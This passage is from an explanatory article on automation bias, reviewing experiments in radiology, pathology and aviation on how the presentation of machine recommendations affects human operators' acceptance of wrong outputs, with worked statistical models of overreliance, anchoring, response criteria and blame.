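# Automation bias: how the presentation of machine recommendations changes what people accept

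## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. It can arise wherever software provides information or recommendations but a person formally makes the decision, such as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside a software rating, a pilot sees a cockpit alert, or a caseworker sees a risk score. The software is called a decision-support system, and the person is called the operator.

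In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category in BI-RADS, the standard scheme for classifying breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These 12 were seeded errors, meaning wrong recommendations that researchers insert to test whether operators catch them.

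The table gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly. The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Number | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
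| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A resident with five months of mammography experience did about as well as a specialist when the suggestion was correct. Scores were 60 points lower among the least experienced readers and 37 points lower among the most experienced when it was wrong. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

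These drops are not a reliable estimate of the effect in clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so the "fall" is a gap between two sets of cases. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28, that difference would account for part of the gap. Inexperienced readers were correct on 19.8% of the 12 images, but they may have followed fewer than 80.2% of the wrong suggestions, because BI-RADS has more than two categories and some readers may have chosen one that was neither correct nor suggested.

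*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study that, unlike the mammogram study, included unaided readings. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial aneurysm-detection software and once without. The software raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Three readers are too few to show that experts are immune, but the least experienced readers' ratings did change on the same images.

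### Commission, omission and aversion

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They defined the bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

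The radiologists who accepted a wrong BI-RADS category made commission errors. Omission errors also occur in breast imaging. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The sample is tiny and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

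An early experiment measured both errors in the same people. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not.

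Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directives (65%), even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted those directives.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Compared with the unaided group, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Based on these totals, keeping the aid is sensible unless those 12 events are the ones that cause crashes.

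On average, the students guessed that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Overestimating the machine's accuracy therefore cannot fully explain automation bias, and researchers have proposed other explanations, including saved effort and shared responsibility.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy justifies. This also leads to worse answers, because operators reject good advice. The same person can show both tendencies, relying too much on the machine in one kind of case and too little in another, so a study that looks only for overreliance can misdescribe its participants.

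### What can change while the content stays fixed

Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the suggestion was right, but not how it was presented. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that publishes the journal, Dratsch named the best way to present AI output as a question for later work. Answering it requires an experiment that keeps the machine's outputs the same, errors included, and changes only the display.

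Presentation, in this sense, is everything about how an output appears apart from its informational content. Suppose a model puts the chance of an error in a tax return at 82%. A tax office could show that result to an auditor in many ways:

| Feature | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "82% chance of an error" | "Audit this return" |
| Label on the person | "High score" | "Suspected fraudster" |
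| Stated source | An AI system | A senior colleague |
| Confidence of the wording | "May contain an error" | "Almost certainly contains an error" |
| Order | Seventh in a list of ten | Top of the list |
| Default | Audit box empty | Audit box already ticked |
| Timing | After the auditor's own reading | Before the auditor opens the file |
| Argument | The result alone | The result with a paragraph defending it |

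The first row distinguishes information displays, which only report a state or score, from recommendation displays, which name the action to take.

Changing how a recommendation is presented can also change its content. "Audit this return" leaves out the number, so comparing the two forms also compares different amounts of information. Confident wording is content if it tracks how often the machine is right, and presentation if an experimenter assigns it at random. A paragraph of argument may contain a fact that the auditor had not noticed. An experiment on any of these features therefore needs to control for whatever else changes with it.

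### Why high acceptance is not itself bias

The acceptance rate is the share of all machine recommendations, right or wrong, that operators follow. It is the simplest measure and the easiest to misread. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow, and it is calculated from far fewer recommendations.

Take 200 yes-or-no cases in which the machine is right 180 times. Operators see its outputs on display A or on display B.

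| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 180 | 171 | 178 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate, of 200 | 89.5% | 97% |
| Overreliance rate, of 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions, of 200 | 183 (91.5%) | 182 (91%) |

The last row follows from the others. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer. Display A therefore yields 171 + 12 = 183 correct decisions, and display B yields 178 + 4 = 182.

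An operator who accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one would have an acceptance rate of 90%. With display A the rate was almost the same, 89.5%, despite 17 mistakes. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor measure of bias. A rise in acceptance could be an improvement if it came entirely from right outputs, but display B doubled the number of wrong outputs accepted.

Accuracy barely registers the change, and a line of algebra explains why. Write m for the machine's accuracy, a for the share of right outputs that operators accept and w for the overreliance rate. Then

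final accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − w).

Between A and B, a rises by 3.9 percentage points and w by 40. With m at 0.9, accuracy changes by 0.9 × 3.9 − 0.1 × 40, a drop of about half a point. Each extra point of acceptance on right outputs offsets nine points of overreliance, because right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, as in Dratsch's 40 test cases, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by about nine points. A change in overreliance can therefore have a large effect on accuracy in a laboratory test with many seeded errors, yet be almost undetectable in the accuracy of people using a good machine in ordinary work.

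Whether the hidden change matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Display A produces 8 accepted errors and 9 rejected right answers; display B produces 16 and 2. If following a bad output does twice the harm of rejecting a good one, A's mistakes add up to 25 units of harm and B's to 34. The aneurysm study gives a real example of this trade-off. The software that misled the least experienced readers also raised the share of aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though this change was not statistically significant.

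Another weakness of acceptance as a measure is that it includes cases in which the operator would have given the same answer without the advice. In many experiments, operators therefore answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward, and researchers report the switch rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this design to compare US Military Academy cadets with the general public. Participants judge from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. A single switch rate combines corrections with new mistakes, so it is more useful to report wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes separately. The rate also depends on whether the denominator includes all cases or only those in which the first answer differed from the advice, because operators have no reason to switch when the advice matches their answer.

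### When the operator and the machine disagree

Deciding whether an operator gave the machine too much weight requires a standard for the right amount. For yes-or-no cases there is a simple one. Let the operator alone be right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right and the operator wrong with probability m(1 − h); the reverse happens with probability h(1 − m). So, given a disagreement,

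P(machine right) = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

This exceeds one half when m(1 − h) > h(1 − m), which simplifies to m > h. An operator with no other information should therefore follow the machine in a disagreement only if the machine is more accurate than the operator.

For a machine that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives these values:

| Operator's accuracy alone | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
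|---|---|
| 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

In the second row, the machine makes half as many errors as the operator but is still wrong in almost a third of their disagreements. An operator who always defers to it raises their accuracy from 80% to 90%, but has an overreliance rate of 100%. It would be odd to call this deference a bias unless something in the individual cases showed which outputs were wrong.

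Independence is a strong assumption, because an image that confuses a radiologist may well confuse the software. Without this assumption, the percentages change but the rule still holds. If the operator and the machine are both wrong on a share c of cases, the machine alone is right on (1 − h) − c of cases and the operator alone on (1 − m) − c. The first share is still larger exactly when m exceeds h. With more than two possible answers, as in BI-RADS, both can be wrong while disagreeing, so the formula doesn't apply without changes.

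The formula should use values for the particular case. A specialist who is right 80% of the time on average may be right 98% of the time about a finding that looks unmistakable, and should then trust their own judgment over a machine that is right 90% of the time. Skitka's experiment is an extreme case of this. The gauges were never wrong, so h was 1 for anyone who read them, and by the formula a directive that contradicted them had no chance of being right. Following it was a mistake by any standard, which makes the study unusually clear evidence of bias.

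The mammogram study is harder to judge because nobody measured h. Diagnostic Imaging reports that inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at a median of 2. Deferring to the AI is reasonable for someone who believes this. The error lay largely in the beliefs, which the 10 correct suggestions at the start had encouraged. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites 1992 work by Lee and Moray that describes the same comparison, in which people side with automation when they trust it more than their own judgement.

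### Lay participants and experts

Much of the experimental literature relies on people who do not do the task for a living. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments with systems that give reasons for their outputs. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. The split largely followed who took part. Five of the studies that found it had recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had participants with relevant training and gave them something other than their work, such as tagging medical articles by topic. Where experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker, and all four studies that found none were of this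 kind. (The subgroups add up to ten and the list repeats one reference, so these counts are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche explain this by motivation, since crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly and checking the machine takes time. The disagreement formula suggests a further reason, which is that lay people have low unaided accuracy (h) on an unfamiliar task. If they are right 60% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time, they should defer in nearly every disagreement, whereas a specialist with 95% accuracy should usually keep their own answer. If both groups follow the machine, their overreliance rates look alike, even though only the specialists were wrong to make a habit of deferring. Without each group's unaided accuracy, we can't tell whether a high rate among lay participants reflects their ignorance of the task.

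The survey cannot show which of these explanations is right, because expertise, motivation and difficulty varied together across the studies. Participants in most of the studies that found bias also had to predict the future, and predictions are harder to make and check. A null result from a few busy specialists is weak evidence that specialists are unaffected.

Direct evidence also shows that professionals are susceptible in their own fields. Dratsch's participants were radiologists reading mammograms. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators of fire. The same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. This suggests that asking experts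 how they would treat a machine's advice is a poor way to measure what they actually do.

Among professionals, the size of the effect varies with seniority and study design. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, participants chose the correct next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the AI estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. That 17-point gap is well under half the gap Dratsch found even among specialists. The decline in diagnostic accuracy came from early-stage residents, while advanced residents held steady. Lay samples therefore probably do inflate estimates of automation bias, but professionals show it too, and beginners in a profession can behave much like crowd workers outside it.

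The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review of general-purpose AI, finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but it similarly concludes that the size and duration of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when they viewed AI more favourably and when a correction took extra effort. The effect of effort fits Ziadeh and Knoche's account of motivation. Evidence from generative-AI tasks has accumulated since the report's previous edition in January 2025, but outside researchers still have little access to data on how people use these systems at work, and few studies have followed the same users for long.

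## Why presentation might change what an operator accepts

An operator who sees a machine's output may look for other evidence, form an estimate, decide whether to check the output, judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and then take an action that someone may later blame them for. Presentation could affect any of these steps, and researchers have proposed mechanisms for each. Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same person at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

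### Ending the search for evidence

The oldest explanation, already present in Mosier's definition, is that operators rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes automation bias as a tendency to disregard contrary information, or not to search for it, once a computer has offered a solution. These two failures need different explanations. An operator who never reads a gauge that contradicts the machine's directive goes wrong before forming any judgment, but if the operator reads it and follows the directive anyway, some other mechanism must explain why the reading counted for so little.

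If operators accept wrong outputs because they don't search enough for other evidence, a display that recommends an action should lead them to accept more wrong outputs than one that only gives information. "Audit this return" looks like the end of the task, while "82% chance of an error" leaves the auditor to decide whether to audit. This difference should disappear when operators have to read all the other evidence before they can answer. It would count against this explanation if eye-tracking showed that people who followed wrong outputs had looked at the contrary evidence as often as people who rejected them.

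Cummings cites an experiment, apparently the one in Skitka's NASA report, in which 39 of 40 students made commission errors, and concludes that they "almost always" followed wrong directives. But that count includes anyone who followed at least one wrong directive. On average, the students followed 65% of them, so many must also have rejected some. This suggests that they still checked the gauges now and then while using the aid.

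### Anchoring on the machine's number

Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. It acts on the estimate itself, so it can affect an operator who has looked at everything. Researchers usually measure the pull as the weight of advice. If I is the operator's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight is

ω = (F − I) / (A − I),

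which rearranges to a weighted average:

F = (1 − ω) × I + ω × A.

A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, while the software estimates 40%. A laboratory needs at least 25% for a reliable DNA test. If the pathologist gives the software's figure a weight of 0.2, the final estimate is 24% and the sample is not tested. A display that raised the weight to 0.3 would bring the estimate to 26%, and the sample would go for testing.

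A large weight is not bias in itself. If the two sets of errors are independent and centred on the truth, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

ω = s² / (s² + t²),

where s is the typical size of the operator's errors and t that of the machine's. Equally good judges should each get 0.5. An operator whose errors are typically twice as large as the machine's should give it 0.8. In practice people tend to give advisers less than half. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. So a description can change the weight, although a true description is also information.

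The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* tested anchoring in professionals. Its 28 participants, most of them pathologists with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The AI was a working cell detector, very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

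In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figures 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still seemed to influence them.

In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The rate among correct experts who received wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 also include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. In another 29 assessments, correct advice reversed an expert's mistake. Agreement with the AI therefore introduced more classification errors than it corrected, even though the average error in the percentage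 estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Overturned judgments were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown, but their average error was larger, at 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. Chance could account for that difference, because with 19 cases on each side and errors that varied by about 20 points, its standard error is roughly 6 points. The increase in general reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, is better supported because it draws on nearly all of the assessments.

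A larger problem is that nobody repeated the task without the AI. An expert who answers 23% one day may answer 27% two weeks later with no advice at all, and that change would count as automation bias if the AI's figure was also wrong and above the line. A second look also tends to correct chance errors in the first, which moves answers toward a reasonably accurate AI's figure even if the expert ignores it. The AI's measured weight of 0.44 is therefore probably too high an estimate of anchoring.

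If anchoring is at work, operators should also move toward a number they know is random. This experiment could not test that stronger prediction. If operators move only toward credible numbers, they are using the advice as information, perhaps with the wrong weight, and anchoring is not needed to explain their behavior.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice, though often not a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking an output against what they stand to gain. In a simple version of this account, an operator checks when

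q × B > k,

where q is the chance that a check will catch an error, B is the benefit of catching it and k is the cost of the effort. Someone who expects to catch an error one time in five gains 10 cents on average from a check if a correct answer pays 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent if it pays 1 cent. If the effort feels like 5 cents' worth of work, they will check in the first case and not in the second.

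Vasconcelos and colleagues used those two payments in an experiment with 114 online participants, who had to find the true exit of a large maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. Each person worked for both payments, and participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the payment was higher.

Presentation affects acceptance by changing k. In another of their experiments, the AI supported its suggestion with a route to the exit, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Some participants saw the route drawn on the maze. Others got the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace themselves. The group with the drawn route followed fewer wrong suggestions in the medium and hard mazes. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

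A case from 1988 shows how hard it can be to check a belief outside the laboratory. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes believed that an approaching aircraft was descending toward them, but it was an Iranian airliner, and it was climbing. Cummings recounts that the tracking display did not show the rate of change of altitude, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction in their heads, on paper or on a calculator, during combat. They shot the airliner down and killed everyone aboard. The display had made it hard to obtain the fact that contradicted their belief, though no machine had recommended firing.

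If researchers infer the effort of checking from whether people check, the account could fit any result. They need a measure of effort fixed in advance, such as the size of the maze. The account would then be wrong if operators followed wrong outputs just as often when a check took one glance as when it took a minute. Reading a gauge is quick, but Skitka's students were also steering with a joystick, and a glance at the gauge took attention away from steering, so they are not a clear counterexample.

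### Labels and the response criterion

A label such as "target" or "suspected fraudster" might influence people by changing how much evidence they demand before agreeing with it. Signal detection theory separates this from the ability to tell targets from non-targets. In the theory, each object gives a person noisy evidence, and the person answers "target" when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion.

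A hit is a target that the person calls a target, and a false alarm is a non-target that they call a target. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, researchers calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination. The second, c, locates the criterion, and a negative value means a readiness to answer "target". Suppose a label has the following effect:

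| | No label | "Target" label |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 90% |
| False alarms | 20% | 35% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.45 |

Discrimination, the person's ability to tell targets from other objects, is practically the same in both columns, but with the label the person needs less evidence to say "target". Among 1,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, the label raises hits from 80 to 90 and false alarms from 180 to 315.

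Whether this is a bias depends on what the label is worth. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and the chance of a target is p, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′.

A criterion of −0.45 is therefore correct for someone whose label means a 68% chance of a target, but a mistake if an experimenter assigned the labels at random.

Telling people what to expect moves their criterion. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, participants tried to detect a barely noticeable tactile stimulus. Their criterion, c, was 0.21 lower when the researchers said the stimulus was likely than when they said it was unlikely.

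A label might instead change what the person perceives, making an ambiguous object look more like a weapon. Hit and false-alarm rates cannot distinguish this from a lower criterion, because adding a constant to all the evidence has the same effect as lowering the criterion by that amount. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, Bang and Rahnev (2017) asked people to judge the average tilt of a series of striped patches and gave them a cue about the answer either before or after the patches. The later cue came too late to alter the sensory signal, yet it shifted the criterion more than the earlier cue did, and d′ did not differ. This favours a change in the decision over a change in perception.

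Brain recordings in *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* showed that cues came to affect the early visual response as participants gained experience, though perhaps only when they judged contrast against a deadline. An operator who has seen the same label every day for a year might therefore respond differently from a volunteer in a single session. These experiments used cues about probability, not a machine's verdict on a person. The criterion account would be wrong about such verdicts if a label changed d′, for instance by raising false alarms without changing hits.

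The same theory applies to advice itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal and incorrect advice as the noise, which separates a general tendency to accept advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. In the earlier example of 200 cases, operators using display A accepted 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.9 and a c of −0.7. With display B they accepted 98.9% and 80%, which gives a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −1.6. Display B made them both readier to accept outputs and worse at spotting errors. Abandoned searches and skipped checks should lower d′, because the operator lacks the facts that would expose the error. If d′ holds steady while c falls, operators can still spot doubtful outputs but accept more of them.

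### Defaults and blame

Operators might accept a machine's recommendation because overruling it is personally risky. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default, so that a mistake is worse for the operator when it goes against the recommendation than when it follows it. This difference affects which action the operator chooses without changing what they believe.

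Consider a judge who must release or jail a defendant. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the harm of releasing someone who reoffends or misses court. To minimise expected harm, the judge should release anyone whose chance of causing trouble is at most

J / (J + R).

With J = 1 and R = 3, the limit is 25%. Now suppose that software recommends jail, and that the judge will suffer an extra cost b if they release the defendant and it goes badly. The limit becomes

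J / (J + R + b),

which is 17% when b = 2. The judge now jails a defendant whom they give a 20% chance of causing trouble, although they believe that release would do less harm. A recommendation to release works the other way. If wrongly jailing someone against that recommendation carries an extra cost of 1, the limit rises to 2/5, or 40%.

If operators follow recommendations because they fear blame, a recommendation should change their decisions even when it tells them nothing new. Albright found this effect among bail judges in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The effect should also shrink when nobody else can see the recommendation. If it persisted in private, fear of blame could not be the whole cause, though McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a private version of this account, in which people feel losses more keenly after departing from the default.

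There is some evidence that people are blamed more for an error when they made it against a machine's advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of jurors sided against the radiologist when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

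Mock jurors' judgments also depended on how the radiologist came to disagree with the AI. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault after a single reading that followed an AI warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan twice. These hypothetical judgments do not show that radiologists change their readings out of fear of a lawsuit.

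### Distance from the act

Operators face blame from other people, but they also judge themselves. Cummings argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do. This happens partly because they are physically remote, as when someone redirects a missile from a thousand miles away, and partly because they tend to treat the computer as an agent that shares the responsibility. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who follows it could feel that the computer made the decision to end life support.

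The two parts of the buffer, remoteness and shared responsibility, should have different effects. Remoteness should make a harmful act easier whether or not a machine recommends it. It could even lower acceptance of the software's advice, by leading an operator to fire when the software advises holding back. Shared responsibility should raise acceptance of harmful recommendations in particular, even if nobody will ever review the decision. The case for a buffer would be weak if showing operators the people affected, with the machine's output unchanged, had no influence on how often they followed a harmful recommendation.

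*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limiting people's options changes how responsible they feel for the outcome. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from, and everyone could also reject all the actions. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than the others, while the groups with two, four and six actions did not detectably differ.

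Having one available action plus the chance to refuse is close to having an "approve" button, so the result is relevant to many real interfaces. But those participants did have less control, so feeling less responsible may have been an accurate judgment. The experiment also measured responsibility only after the crash, so it doesn't show whether people who feel less responsible go on to accept more wrong recommendations, which would have to be true for the buffer to explain automation bias.

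### When the stakes rise

The mechanisms disagree about what happens when a decision matters more:

| Mechanism | Predicted acceptance of wrong outputs at higher stakes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the search | Lower, if operators can choose to keep looking | Importance prompts a wider search |
| Anchoring | About the same | More effort does not remove the pull |
| Cost of checking | Lower | A check is worth more |
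| Response criterion | Higher or lower | It depends on which mistake became more costly |
| Default and blame | Higher, if blame grows faster than harm | Overruling the machine becomes riskier |
| Moral buffer | Higher | There is a heavier burden to shed |

In the earlier example, with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the best criterion c is about 0.8 if a false alarm does four times the harm of a miss, and about −0.8 if the harms are reversed. People can manage shifts of this size. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, participants' criterion was −0.13 in a condition designed to make them lenient and 0.73 in one designed to make them strict. An operator should therefore be less willing to accept a "target" label when the main fear is killing a civilian than when it is letting an attacker through.

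The condition on blame follows from the judge's formula. If J, R and b all double, the limit stays at 17%. If J and R double but b quadruples, from 2 to 8, the limit falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. Operators are more inclined to follow the machine in serious cases only when the penalty for overruling it rises more steeply than the harm, which is plausible where a death leads to an inquiry but a minor error does not.

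Most experiments on stakes have used money. The bonus in the maze experiment reduced overreliance, as expected if overreliance depends on the effort of checking. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested anchoring and three other biases with 1,236 students in Nairobi, at stakes that reached more than a month's income. The students took 40% longer to answer at the highest stakes, but did little or no better. The contrast suggests that incentives help when people can look up the answer but do little when the problem lies in their estimate, although the Nairobi tasks did not involve a machine adviser.

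A cash bonus rewards the right answer however the participant reached it and adds no extra penalty for overruling the machine, so it cannot show the effect of blame. Accountability at work can reduce errors or increase them. Cummings cites a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors. But a hospital that asked its doctors for a justification only when they overruled the software would raise b, and McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that its doctors would then follow more wrong recommendations.

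## Experiments on the form of the output: information, recommendation or command

Several of the mechanisms above imply that operators will accept more wrong outputs from a recommendation display ("Audit this return") than from an information display ("82% chance of an error"). A clean test needs both displays to be based on the same information from the machine.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, had taken up this question by 1990, when Crocoll and Coury published *Status or Recommendation*, a conference paper on aids for identifying aircraft. In this literature, a "status" display gives information and a "command" display gives a recommendation. The word "command" is misleading, because the operator can still refuse.

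### Pilots and computer-proposed routes

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, reroute four flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning program. All three versions displayed the weather and calculated the time and fuel a route would take. With the first, pilots drew all the routes themselves. With the second, they could also ask the program to find a route after setting limits on turbulence and precipitation. The third let pilots do both and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

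| Pilots, out of ten, who | Drew routes only | Could request a route | Got a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the program's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: took the efficient northern detour | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: chose the program's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: took the program's northern detour | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The program's routes were reasonable in every case but the third. In the second case, its suggestion helped pilots avoid a mistake. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which added about 3% to fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three of the pilots in that group had never looked at the wind display.

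In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who drew their own routes kept farther away from it. Layton and colleagues attribute this to drawing the route. To place the next leg, a pilot had to zoom in on a point close to the storm, and seeing that point so near the storm made the pilot consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

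That difference mattered more in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, which could have grown and merged. When the program suggested this route automatically, four of ten pilots chose it. One in ten chose it without any suggestion, so Layton and colleagues' conclusion that a design can induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan is too strong. The paper gives no significance test for this case, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference.

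The pilots' actions before choosing are more informative than the count. Nine of the ten who got the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of those who drew their own and three of those who could request one. This comparison favours the first group, who began with one route already on the screen. Several pilots in that group produced the better western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence in its last third, rejected it for that reason alone and returned to the machine's suggestion. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

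These pilots looked at the alternative but held it to a stricter standard than the route the program had given them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators accept a wrong output because they stop looking. Layton and colleagues therefore call labels such as "overreliance" shallow, since they don't explain where the reasoning went wrong. Having pilots draw their own routes didn't guarantee a good choice either. In the third case, one pilot who did so flew all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

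However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the output's form. Pilots who drew their own routes never received the program's solution, so the experiment compares a recommendation with no recommendation. The groups also differed in when the suggestion arrived.

### Status and command displays

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, came closer to directly comparing information with commands. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display that showed instructions for responding to it. The displays were accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others.

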